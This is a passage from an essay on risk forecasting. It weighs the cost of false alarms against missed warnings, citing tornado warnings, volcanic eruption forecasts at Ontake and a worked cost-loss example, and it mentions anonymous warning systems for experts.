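Forecasters can use concern for their credibility as an excuse not to warn. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, notes that scientists who warn of new catastrophic risks may face disapproval as doomsayers, although wrongly dismissing such a warning can be extremely harmful. Institutions can make the same mistake. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, the US National Weather Service said in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent. The evidence for that effect is mixed, and raising the threshold for warnings tends to mean more missed tornadoes.

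Volcanoes provide the strongest numerical case for accepting false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied forecasting models to past seismic data. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that acting on the forecasts would have reduced losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. The estimate covers one eruption and assumes that people would have acted in time. Ardid and colleagues recommend lower warning thresholds only if officials can maintain trust and compliance. That may be easier at Ontake than elsewhere, because officials can close the trails to the summit.

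The extended cost-loss rule shows when a concern for trust could justify waiting. Suppose C is 5, r is 80%, and the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 100. If a false alarm causes a future loss of 10, the threshold is only 0.17%, so trust is a poor reason not to warn. But a false alarm could also reduce the response to a later warning about the same disaster. If there is a 20% chance that the forecaster will need to give that later warning, and the response to it would fall by 10 percentage points, the future loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200, and the threshold rises to about 2.5%.

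Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive while people can still act on it. If this is the last chance to prevent the disaster, waiting can't preserve trust for a later warning about it. The forecaster still has to justify the estimate of 10,000.

A forecaster who decides to wait can write down the current probability, the reason for waiting and a date for reconsidering. They can also tell people who can investigate privately. Caviola and colleagues propose anonymous warning systems for experts, which would reduce the personal risk of speaking up. Because the public couldn't check an anonymous expert's record, whoever runs the system would need to examine the evidence and confidentially score each expert's earlier warnings.
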